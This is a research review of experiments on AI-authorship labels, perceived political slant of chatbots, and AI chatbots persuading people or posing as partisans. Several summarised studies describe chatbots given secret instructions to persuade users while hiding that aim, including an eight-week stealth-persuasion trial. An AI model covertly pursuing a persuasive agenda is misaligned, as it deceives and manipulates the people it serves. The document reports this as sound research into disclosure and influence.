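In Britain, an AI label did make readers trust an article less. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed 3,861 adults a page that looked like a BBC News article about universal basic income, a policy of paying everyone a regular sum whether or not they work. Some read a one-sided article, "A Brighter Future for All in the UK", and others read a balanced one that included critics' worries about cost and jobs. For half the participants, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the line "Disclaimer: This report was generated by ChatGPT,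 an artificial intelligence."

The participants came from a panel that recruits people at randomly chosen addresses, so they represent the British public better than volunteers from an online survey site. The label lowered their confidence in the article's accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale (about 4% of the scale's range) and their interest in learning more about basic income by 0.096 points on a four-point scale (about 3%). Support for basic income fell by only 0.022 points on a five-point scale (p = .62), and general concern about online misinformation did not detectably change.

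The label could have lowered support by as much as 0.11 points or raised it by as much as 0.07. Wang and colleagues suggest that support for a policy depends more on lasting political views than on one article. But people who read the one-sided article supported basic income 0.306 points more than people who read the balanced one. They were also 0.101 points less confident that the article was accurate.

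Readers can trust a text less and still find its argument convincing. Someone who doubts a journalist's figures on the cost of basic income may still be moved by the idea that nobody should have to choose between heating and eating. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, note that improving people's opinion of a message does not necessarily make it more persuasive. A finding that an AI label lowers trust therefore does not show that the label makes the text less persuasive.

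The evidence is still consistent with a small loss of trust leading to an equally small loss of persuasion. Suppose people's opinions change in proportion to how accurate they think a message is. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, people rated accuracy at about 64 out of 100 and moved by about 9.4 points. A label that lowered perceived accuracy by 4 points, the equivalent of the British label's effect on a 100-point scale, would reduce that shift by about 6%, to 8.8 points. The American study had enough participants to detect a difference of about 3 points between labels, but detecting one of 0.6 points would take about 25 times as many people.

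The two studies also found different effects on trust. In the American study, the AI label changed accuracy ratings by −0.35 points compared with no label, with a margin of error from −2.67 to 1.96. The British drop, equivalent to about 4 points on that scale, falls outside this range. The wording may explain the difference, since "expert AI model" sounds more reliable than "ChatGPT". Familiarity with AI may also explain it. Many of the American participants, who came from Prolific, already used AI tools, while 53% of the British participants who answered a question about generative AI had heard little or nothing about it, or weren't sure.

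Wang and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the second explanation. Before showing the article, they gave a random half of the participants a short text explaining that generative AI can write like a person and that news organisations had begun to use it. The label lowered confidence in accuracy by 0.243 points among people who hadn't read this text and by about 0.08 among those who had. The researchers had expected the text to make the label more damaging, but they suggest it may have made AI writing seem normal. If so, the label's effect on trust should shrink as more people use AI.

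### Do readers notice the label?

A label saying that AI wrote a text can't change the opinions of people who overlook it, and König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) found in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* that many people do. They asked 774 German adults to read a short text by ChatGPT about diets, food supplements or snacks. For about half of them, a line below the text read, in German, "Note: This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

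Of the 383 people who saw this line, only 159 (41.5%) later said that the text had named its source, and 135 (about 35%) correctly identified that source as ChatGPT or AI. The others may have missed the label, or they may have forgotten it, since they answered several questions and wrote a message to a friend before the researchers asked about it. People with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to identify the source.

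The label did not significantly change how trustworthy, interesting or clear people found the text, or whether they intended to follow its advice. Average trust was slightly lower with the label, 5.21 compared with 5.38 on a scale from 1 to 7 (p = .061). The drop could be larger among readers who noticed the label. If only those readers (41.5%) reacted, their trust would have to fall by about 0.4 points to lower the average by 0.17.

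People who noticed the label were less willing to share the text than people who overlooked it, averaging 3.34 compared with 3.83. But the researchers did not randomly assign who noticed, and people shown no label averaged 3.61, about midway between the two groups. The difference could arise simply because attentive readers share less. König and colleagues also found that only 17 of the 569 people who wrote a message telling a friend about the text mentioned AI.

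Readers may have overlooked the labels in this German study, which could explain why it found so little, but that doesn't explain the results on political messages. Nearly all of Gallegos and colleagues' participants believed the AI label. In the British study, enough people noticed the line at the bottom of the article to lower its average accuracy rating. Overlooking a label should also weaken its effects on both trust and persuasion, so inattention alone would not lower trust while leaving support unchanged.

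### Telling people what the chatbot is for

A newer experiment tested labels in conversation instead of on a fixed text. It ran in the week before 2 August 2026, when the European Union's AI Act began requiring companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They told participants that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade.

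Everyone talked to the same chatbot, but the researchers randomly varied what people saw around it:

- The first group saw no label.
- The second saw a card with the EU's "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it.
- The third saw the same label, and the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the policy it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

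Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the first group, 13.1 in the second and 6.3 in the third. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference within 3.7 points as too small to matter. The AI label's estimated effect was 0.06 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way, which is well within that limit. This is stronger evidence that the label made little difference than a result that is just not statistically significant, because the researchers tested directly whether the effect was close to zero.

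In the second group, 97.8% of people remembered the label. It probably made no difference because people already knew they were talking with an AI. In all three groups, 98 to 99% said they had talked with an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of the people who saw no label wrongly remembered one. The party labels in Sabin-Miller and colleagues' study may have had little effect for the same reason. AI labels might matter more on social media posts, where readers often can't tell who or what wrote the text, but this experiment did not test that.

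A 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite, found a similar result for conspiracy theories. Conversations with an AI reduced belief in them by about as much whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

By contrast, learning the chatbot's purpose halved its effect. People in the third group argued back more in their minds, found the conversation more manipulative, and rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a scale from 0 to 100. They did not become noticeably angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no label (3.4 versus 3.0), so the weaker effect did not come from people leaving early. The estimated effect of the disclosure was negative for all 60 issues and did not detectably depend on whether people had supported the policy beforehand.

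This resembles Robison's experiments, in which a hint that lobbyists had influenced a party's position cut the party's influence roughly in half. In both cases, people discounted a message when they learned something about the speaker's motives that they couldn't have worked out from the message. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide its aim all at once. The instruction to hide its aim may account for much of the effect, and a notice reading only "this chatbot wants to persuade you" might have a smaller effect.

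The chatbot still moved people by 6.3 points after they had read its instructions. Disclosure also relies on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot, because a campaign could mislead people about the chatbot's purpose. The researchers conclude that disclosures should be legally binding and open to checks.

### What people think of campaigns that use AI

Being persuaded by a message is different from approving of how it reached you. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name a political issue that mattered to them, then imagine that a campaign with a different position on it had contacted them. The study randomly varied whether the contact came from a human campaigner or an "AI campaign chatbot", and whether it shared information and answered questions or used persuasion techniques to change the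 person's opinion.

The table shows how much each feature changed people's ratings on scales from 1 to 7. The AI columns compare a chatbot with a human, and the persuasion columns compare an attempt to persuade with an offer of information.

| Rating | AI, US | AI, UK | Persuasion, US | Persuasion, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
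| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Threat to one's freedom to choose | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Intention to avoid future campaigns | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the first three in the top row. Using AI made the campaign less acceptable by about as much as trying to persuade did, but people felt that persuasion was a far greater threat to their freedom. Using AI had the larger effect on agreement with the statement "This kind of outreach is not how campaigns should operate". Jungherr and Rauchfleisch conclude that people object to AI mainly because it seems an inappropriate speaker in politics, and resist persuasion mainly because it pressures them.

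In the United States, people's objections to AI and to persuasion added together, while in Britain they partly overlapped. The researchers had expected the combination to be worse than the sum of the two. In Britain, using AI worsened people's view of the organisation by about 0.63 points when the contact was informational, but by only about 0.33 when it was persuasive. Campaigns that only inform voters may therefore lose more goodwill by using a chatbot than campaigns that try to persuade them.

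The effects also varied with participants' political position, which they rated from 1 (left) to 7 (right). In the United States, people further to the left reacted more strongly to the use of AI on some of the six ratings. In Britain, people further to the left reacted more strongly to persuasion on all six. People across the political spectrum still mostly reacted in the same direction. The researchers had not planned this analysis, which makes it more likely that some of the differences arose by chance. However, the American pattern is consistent with the party results in Gallegos and colleagues' study, where Democrats seemed to respond less well to the AI label than Republicans did.

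The study's closest measure of how strongly someone supports a party is a question about feelings towards people on the other side of the chosen issue, since a position on the left–right scale doesn't measure strength of support. Americans who felt colder towards their opponents objected more to the AI on four of the six ratings, while in Britain these feelings made no clear difference. The American result fits Fuller and colleagues' finding that dislike of the other side predicts reactions to its endorsements better than ideology does. But every campaign in the outreach study disagreed with the participant, so it can't show whether people would object as much to a chatbot from their own side.

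Participants also judged a description of a chatbot and never talked to one. They were no less willing to talk to the AI than to a human campaigner, possibly because most were reluctant to talk to any opponent about an issue they cared about. In the later chatbot experiment, the AI label alone did not make people judge the campaign more harshly, but learning the chatbot's instructions did. The two results are compatible, because everyone in that experiment knew they were talking to an AI and had no human campaigner to compare it with. A campaign that tracked only whether people answered its chatbot and changed their minds would miss the damage to its reputation.

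## Do people of both parties trust AI as a neutral source?

Americans of both parties will accept political information from an AI model, but they accept less of it after learning that the model leans towards the other side. Studies of fact-checks provide the best evidence that trust in AI can be unaffected by party loyalty. When people choose between news sources, they trust an all-AI outlet about as little as one that favours their opponents. An AI model's slant can influence people even when nobody mentions it, but only if they ask the model about the topic.

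### The hope for an impartial referee

An AI model doesn't vote or belong to a party, so readers might judge its output without asking which party it favors. Psychologists use the term "machine heuristic" for the assumption that machines are objective and accurate.

Researchers first tested this hope on fact-checks. *Using Alternative Sources to Decrease Partisan Biases in the Fact-Checking Process* (University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, 2023) describes an experiment by Myojung Chung, Won-Ki Moon and S. Mo Jones-Jang. The 645 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, read a mock Facebook post with false information about one of the parties, then a message saying a fact-check had found it false. The researchers randomly credited the fact-check to human experts, AI, a crowd of ordinary users, or human experts working with AI.

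People found the fact-check less credible when it cleared the other party of a false accusation than when it cleared their own. This gap was significantly smaller when the label named AI or the crowd, but it persisted when the label named human experts, alone or with AI. However, the label naming both experts and AI reduced the gap among people who strongly believed that AI is unbiased and error-free.

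On average, people found the AI-labelled and expert-labelled messages about equally credible. The gap was smaller with the AI label, which suggests that the label made people more accepting of corrections they disliked and less accepting of corrections they liked. The crowd label also reduced the gap, but people rated those messages the least credible, so people can see a source as neutral and still not find it reliable.

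Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang (2023) reported in *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?* that AI labels had a similar effect on pandemic fact-checks. Moon and Lee Ann Kahlor later found less partisan bias towards AI fact-checks on climate change, nuclear energy and COVID-19, according to *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online*, another summary from the Florida college. These experiments used a generic "AI" label that named no company or owner. Their main results also concern how credible people found the fact-check, not whether they stopped believing the false claim.

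### Choosing between AI and partisan news

If people think AI is impartial, they might at least prefer its news to news from the other side. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) predicted this in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* and planned their analysis in advance. They showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of mock Facebook posts with news headlines. Half the participants picked the more trustworthy post in each pair, and the other half picked the one they would rather read.

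The researchers randomly varied the outlet, the byline, the headline's slant, the issue and the number of likes. The outlets were Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News and an invented source called "AI News". The researchers told participants that AI News published items generated without human intervention. The same headline could appear under different outlets. If the outlet made no difference, people would choose each outlet about half the time.

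| Source of the post | Chosen as more trustworthy | Chosen to read |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet on the reader's side | 64% | 58% |
| AI News | 41% | 45% |
| Outlet on the other side | 40% | 42% |

These percentages exaggerate the advantage of outlets on the reader's own side, because partisan outlets never carried headlines that favoured the opposing party and AI News never carried a journalist's byline. After adjusting for the other features, Zoizner and colleagues estimated that people were 15 percentage points more likely to trust a post from their own side's outlet than one from AI News. They found no detectable difference in trust between AI News and the other side's outlets. People also trusted CBS News, the outlet in the middle, more than AI News.

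AI News had no track record, and people may distrust any outlet they have never heard of. The bylines are a better test of trust in AI itself, since they could appear on posts from familiar outlets. People were 11 points more likely to choose a post as trustworthy when it had a human byline rather than an AI byline, and 10 points more likely to choose to read it.

AI News had similarly low standing on divisive issues (abortion and immigration) and less divisive ones (veterans and infrastructure). Its standing also didn't depend on how partisan people were or how much they trusted AI in general. The main analysis groups outlets by whether they match the reader's party, so it doesn't show whether Democrats or Republicans trusted AI News more.

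This doesn't contradict the fact-check experiments, which tested whether the two parties' supporters judged a message differently. An AI outlet could be neutral in that sense but still unpopular if both sides gave it the same low rating.

### An AI lie detector in Rome

Manghi, in *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, found signs that AI can even strengthen political bias. At Luiss, a university in Rome, 76 people judged whether short news items were true or false, and correct answers could earn them money. They judged ten items in each of three phases:

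1. People had written all the items, including the false ones.
2. ChatGPT had written the false items, but participants didn't know this.
3. ChatGPT had again written the false items, and each item came with an AI estimate of the probability that it was true.

The estimates came from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, though participants learned only that an AI had produced them.

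Manghi measured how well each item suited a participant's politics with a simple formula:

congruence = (participant's position − 5) / 5 × direction of the item

The position is the participant's answer on the relevant issue, from 0 to 10. The direction is +1 for items that support the conservative end and −1 for items that support the progressive end. Someone who answers 9 on restricting immigration scores 0.8 on an item about excessive migration and −0.8 on an item that supports openness.

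Average accuracy barely changed between phases, but participants tended to accept false news that fit their views and reject true news that didn't. This tendency was stronger in the third phase, when AI was an explicit part of the task, and participants also rejected more true items. They seemed to disregard the AI's weaker signals whether or not these fit their views, so the AI's advice alone did not seem to provoke partisan reactions.

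The experiment can't show that mentioning AI caused the stronger bias. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, with different news items in each, so tiredness or harder items could have produced the change. Manghi therefore treats the results as comparisons between phases, not as isolated effects of AI. The experiment also had only 76 participants, all from one laboratory's pool, so the finding needs testing in a larger study that randomizes the order.

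### A warning that ChatGPT is on the other side

DiGiuseppe and Robison directly tested what happens when people hear that an AI favours the other party, in an experiment where ChatGPT argued against people's economic misconceptions. The experiment ran from 17 December 2025 to 4 January 2026 and covered six beliefs that most academic economists reject, including that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. In the initial survey, 93% of people held at least one of these beliefs.

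Each participant had a three-round conversation about one such belief with GPT-4.1, which participants knew as ChatGPT. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence. Before the conversation, the control group saw a blank screen, a second group read a general notice that AI systems can have biases, and two more groups read that ChatGPT leaned towards the party they opposed. The light version of this warning mentioned only ChatGPT's training data, while the strong version added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

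The strong warning told Republicans that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. It told Democrats that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had criticized their party. Republicans also saw a photograph of Altman with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, and Democrats saw one of him with Trump. The facts and photographs were genuine, so true information about Altman could make the same chatbot look like an opponent to either party.

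The table shows how far participants' belief in the misconception fell, on a scale from 0 to 4. The intervals are the margins of error on the loss of persuasion.

| Screen before the conversation | Average fall in belief | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1.20 | – |
| Light warning | 0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| Strong warning | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

In the control group, 34.4% of people completely reversed their view, either by dropping the misconception or by choosing the economists' statement instead. After the strong warning, 22.1% did. The general notice about bias had almost no effect (0.03 points on the same scale), so the effect of the warnings depended on the direction of the alleged bias. The light warning had nearly as large an effect as the strong one, which suggests the material on Altman added little.

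ChatGPT kept about three-quarters of its influence after the warnings, whereas a hint of lobbying or the disclosure of a campaign chatbot's instructions cut influence in half. Between 76% and 80% of DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants correctly remembered whether they had read about a bias and which one, so the warnings' effect could be somewhat larger than the average among people who took them in.

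The researchers also wanted to know how the warning worked. People might have stopped paying attention, dismissed the chatbot's evidence, or argued back. The researchers had another AI model read the conversations two at a time and pick the one in which the human was more argumentative, then repeat the task for dismissiveness. They combined these choices into a score for each person, much as chess rankings combine the results of many games.

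People who read the strong warning wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of being more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison say this fits motivated reasoning. It could also fit the shortcut explanation, since people with good reason to doubt a speaker also have good reason to question what it says. Most people did not ignore the AI's arguments, which is consistent with both explanations.

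The warning also changed opinions of AI more broadly. After the strong version, people rated the chatbot's arguments as 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. They were also less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their views again (0.20) and less supportive of politicians using AI to learn about policy (0.24).

### Did one party react more?

DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, between strong and weak partisans, or between people with more and less hostility to the other party. It also didn't detectably depend on trust in AI, knowledge of the topic, or whether the misconception suited the person's party.

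However, the researchers aimed for about 500 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.15 standard deviations. The strong warning's average effect was 0.22, with a standard error of 0.056. Comparing the effects in two equal halves of the sample doubles the standard error to about 0.11, so the difference between them has a margin of error of ±0.22, as large as the average effect itself. The difference between strong and weak partisans would have to be about 0.31 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

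The same arithmetic gives a rough range for the difference between the parties. The warning's estimated effect was larger among Democrats, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .40). If the sample had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the difference would be about 0.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.13 to 0.31. At the top of that range, the warning's effect would be 0.38 among Democrats and 0.07 among Republicans. At the bottom, it would be 0.16 among Democrats and 0.29 among Republicans.

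The data therefore make it unlikely that only Republicans react to claims of AI bias, but they do not show that the parties react equally. A weaker effect among Republicans would make sense, because people who already believe a warning learn less from it, and Republicans in the control group were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. Among people who read either warning, that difference between the parties was not significant.

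Strong partisans could also react more than weak partisans by an amount too small for the study to detect. But the researchers made independents choose the party they were closer to and counted them as weak partisans. This should have sharpened the contrast with strong partisans, so the lack of a visible difference is some evidence against a very large one.

No group read that ChatGPT favoured their own party. The experiment shows the cost of seeming hostile, but not whether seeming friendly would have made the chatbot more persuasive. (The next section covers chatbots that openly take on a party identity.)

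### A slant that people can see

DiGiuseppe and Robison varied only the warnings in their experiment and gave the model the same instructions throughout. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) instead built two chatbots with real slants, one left and one right, to check political headlines. Each chatbot had a matching persona and drew mainly on outlets from its own side, such as The Guardian or Breitbart. A short tutorial listed some of these outlets, and coloured badges marked each source's leaning. Nobody told participants outright that the chatbots were partisan, but most worked out which way each one leaned.

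In the first study, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5, discussed four with each chatbot, and rated them again. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot for all eight headlines.

| Headline and chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, correctly called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, wrongly called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
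| False headline, correctly called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, wrongly called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People moved towards the chatbot's verdict even when its political leaning was opposite to their own, and even when the verdict was wrong. Both chatbots were right about most headlines, partly because they were instructed to include fact-checking sites where possible.

The chatbot's politics mattered only when a true headline was uncongenial to the reader. In that case, a chatbot that the reader saw as politically distant raised trust in the headline less. In the first study's regression, each extra point of perceived distance from the chatbot changed the rise in trust by 0.099 − 0.051 × (the reader's distance from the headline), with distances on a 7-point political scale. For a headline four points away, a chatbot that seemed three points further off would raise trust by about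 0.3 points less, roughly a third of the average rise. For headlines close to the reader's own views, He and colleagues found no reliable difference when they compared the ratings directly, although the formula turns positive there, as if an opponent's confirmation of welcome news carried extra weight.

When people could choose a chatbot, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. So partisanship affected which AI people consulted much more than how they responded to its verdicts.

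### A slant that nobody mentions

Other experiments hide the AI's political slant completely. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans talked with a version of GPT-3.5 instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants knew only that they were talking to an AI.

In one task, participants gave their opinion on obscure topics before and after asking a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot about them. The topics included covenant marriage, which conservatives tend to support, and the Lacey Act of 1900, which liberals tend to support. On the liberal topics, the odds of a larger move to the conservative side were about four times as high after talking with the conservative model as after talking with the neutral one, for Democrats and Republicans alike. The liberal model moved people no further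 to the liberal side on those topics than the neutral model did, perhaps because the neutral model had already moved them in that direction.

In the other task, each participant played a mayor dividing money between four services, showed the plan to the chatbot and then revised it. The table shows the average change, as a share of the budget, among people whose chatbot leaned against their party.

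| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Welfare | −2.7 points | +3.4 points |
| Public safety | +3.0 points | −6.6 points |
| Veterans | +5.5 points | −1.8 points |

All these changes were clearly different from zero except the Republicans' cut to veterans' services, which could be chance. People who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as people who didn't, while those who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less. Neither comparison was randomized, so they don't show whether noticing the bias or knowing about AI changes how much people are influenced. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings were randomized, so they are better evidence that learning about a bias reduces its influence.

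These participants had to discuss politics with the chatbot. In everyday use, the subject may hardly come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered one of three groups for eight weeks, starting on 5 August 2026:

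- One group used the ordinary assistant.
- Another used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income, whenever the subject could come up naturally.
- The third used the ordinary assistant and then, in the final survey, had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. They chose basic income because few people have fixed opinions on it and it fits easily into conversations about work and money.

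Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would have shifted support by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The main obstacle was that the assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the secretly instructed assistant had seen it mention the subject. The researchers then gave every group economic news stories and suggested questions about money, which raised the share to 60%. If the hidden arguments affected only those 60%, the effect among them was about 0.034 / 0.60 = 0.057 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The assistant's instructions also limited it to mentioning basic income in passing,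 at most once per conversation.

These results don't show that people see through a biased assistant. Earlier in the experiment, Velez and colleagues secretly told the assistant to present social media favourably to some participants, and paid everyone to discuss social media with it. The slant moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.101 three weeks later. Fisher and colleagues also found that a hidden slant changed opinions when people discussed the topic with the assistant. Hidden slant is therefore likely to matter most for people who ask chatbots about politics, and by one estimate a fifth of Americans already ask ChatGPT.

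### How AI models became a party matter

That estimate comes from a survey described in *AI's Political Architecture*, a Free Systems newsletter article by one of the researchers who measure how slanted Americans think AI models are. The researchers ask many models contested political questions, show people the answers and ask which way, if any, each answer leans. This method measures reactions to the text itself, since the answers carried no model names, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

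In one study, 10,007 Americans judged answers from 24 models to 30 questions, making 180,126 judgements in total. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's Gemini models as the most neutral. On 18 of the 30 questions, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left.

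In a later round, covering models released by late summer 2025, people rated Grok's answers the most left-leaning, and Gemini was again the exception. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but even Democrats saw it in three of the five main models. Answers that favoured a party got higher ratings from its supporters than from other people. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers that seemed to have no slant, so both parties appear to want a neutral AI.

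Testing has also found that some chatbots often present only the left-leaning side. In a 2026 Washington Post investigation reported by The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 80% of its answers and Grok 4.3 in 40%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab promotes as conservative, gave only the left-leaning side in half of its answers.

Politicians now openly argue about whether AI is neutral. Trump has called AI "woke" and signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, while prominent Democrats have warned that AI can repeat the racial and gender biases in its data. Some left-wing organizers have also urged people to drop ChatGPT because of donations by AI companies and their executives. When DiGiuseppe and Robison ran their experiment, most people in the control group still had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics,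 so such claims could change minds.

Republicans see more left-wing slant in AI answers than Democrats do but have a better opinion of OpenAI. In the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations (Axios, 2026), OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has clashed with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses, was 1 point. The poll measured general reputation, so Democrats may be reacting to job losses or data centres rather than political bias.

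People can also associate a particular chatbot's name with a party. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed 1,671,841 fact-check requests that users of the social network X made to two chatbots between February and September 2025. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity, an AI search service. When both chatbots checked the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called the claim true and the other false.

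The researchers also showed fact-checks to 1,592 Americans. The checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. In 2025, people who rated answers without knowing which AI wrote them thought Grok's leaned furthest left, so its appeal to Republicans probably comes more from its name and owner than from what it writes.

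## What happens when AI speaks as a partisan or for a politician?

A chatbot that speaks for the opposing party can make people feel warmer towards that party, but most of the effect fades within weeks, and people's own opinions hardly change. AI messages that imitate a party's style are not much more persuasive to that party's supporters. British readers found AI-written answers presented under the names of politicians and other public figures more authentic than the answers those people had really given. A politician's name probably changes agreement with AI-written text much as it does with human-written text, but this is an inference from experiments on human speakers.

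### A chatbot with a party and an opinion

Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether a political conversation reduces hostility between parties when the other person breaks expectations. This is hard to test with human partners because people who talk to a supporter of the other party usually also meet disagreement, so either the partner's party or the disagreement could explain the result. Researchers can look for unusual pairs, but matching people is expensive and leaves some without a partner, and researchers can't control how warm or attentive each partner is. With a chatbot, they can choose the party and the opinion separately and keep the rest of the conversation roughly the same.

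In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each picked an issue that mattered to them and wrote a short statement of their position. They then had up to four exchanges with a GPT-4.1 chatbot, which played a Democrat or Republican who shared or opposed that position. For example, a Democrat who opposed tariffs might talk to a Republican chatbot that also opposed tariffs. The researchers told every chatbot to stay civil.

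Participants rated their warmth towards each party's supporters from 0 to 100. Before the conversation they gave their own side 74 on average and the other side 27, a gap of 47.5 points. They also estimated where each party's supporters stood on the issue the participant had chosen, and these estimates were 49.5 points apart. The table shows how much smaller each gap was than among people who talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them.

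| Chatbot | Gap in warmth | Perceived gap on the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.12 | −4.62 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.29 | −9.64 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.02 | about −0.9 |

(The last figure follows from the averages that Kim and colleagues report.)

The hostility fell in different ways depending on the speaker. After talking to an opponent who agreed with them, people felt 4.27 points warmer towards the other party and 1.03 points cooler towards their own. After talking to an ally who disagreed, they mainly felt cooler towards their own party, by 2.28 points.

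Because the design crosses party with opinion, simple averages can separate three influences on the gap in warmth:

- A chatbot from the other party, rather than the participant's own, narrowed the gap by (5.29 + 3.02) / 2 − (0 + 3.12) / 2 = 2.6 points.
- A chatbot that disagreed, rather than agreed, narrowed it by (3.12 + 3.02) / 2 − (0 + 5.29) / 2 = 0.4 points.
- A chatbot whose opinion didn't fit its party, rather than one whose opinion did, narrowed it by (3.12 + 5.29) / 2 − (0 + 3.02) / 2 = 2.7 points.

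The chatbot's party and surprise mattered about equally, while disagreement alone mattered little. Kim and colleagues estimate the effect of surprise at between 1.5 and 3.9 points, but they had not planned that analysis. The effect of an opponent who disagreed is also doubtful. It disappeared when the researchers looked only at the 1,456 people who correctly identified the chatbot's stance, and they suspect that the instruction to stay civil produced it.

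The 5.29-point drop is a difference between two chatbot conversations. The study had no group without a chatbot, so part of the drop could come from people becoming more partisan after talking to an agreeable ally.

None of the chatbots detectably moved participants' positions towards or away from the middle of the scale. Participants had chosen an issue they cared about and had just written down their views, which probably made them hard to persuade. The result still shows that a speaker's party can change people's opinion of the party without changing their opinion of the policy.

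At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered what looked like an unrelated survey. The gap in warmth among those who had met an agreeable opponent was now only 1.23 points smaller than in the comparison group, with a margin of error from 3.4 points smaller to 1.0 points larger. The effect of talking to an ally who disagreed clearly lasted. These participants still thought their party's supporters were further from their own position, by 3.9 points, compared with 5.4 straight after the conversation.

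People also liked the surprising conversations less. Satisfaction on a five-point scale was 0.28 points lower with an opponent who agreed with them than with an ally who agreed, and 0.80 points lower with an ally who disagreed. Trust in AI was lower in all three groups than in the comparison group, and the gap was nearly twice as large when the chatbot's opinion clashed with its party as when an opponent disagreed as expected. Participants also thought the surprising chatbots represented their parties less accurately.

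Democrats became less hostile after either kind of surprise, while Republicans did so only after talking to an opponent who agreed with them. But each group had only about 230 to 260 people from each party, and separate tests within each party do not show that the parties differed.

### A stand-in for the other party

Kim and colleagues designed some of their chatbots to be surprising. In five experiments with a total of 3,960 American partisans, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues instead told chatbots to act like a typical supporter of the other party (*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, 2026).

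The first study tested whether people would rather talk to an AI opponent than a human one. The 608 participants repeatedly chose between a three-minute conversation about immigration and a period spent thinking about their own death. The researchers adjusted the length of that period after each choice until the person found the two options about equally unpleasant. Participants had to carry out their final choice. On average, three minutes with a human opponent were as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.06 minutes for an AI opponent. The speaker's party and the topic were the same in both groups, so the difference comes from whether the partner was a person or an AI.

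The other four experiments measured what the conversations did.

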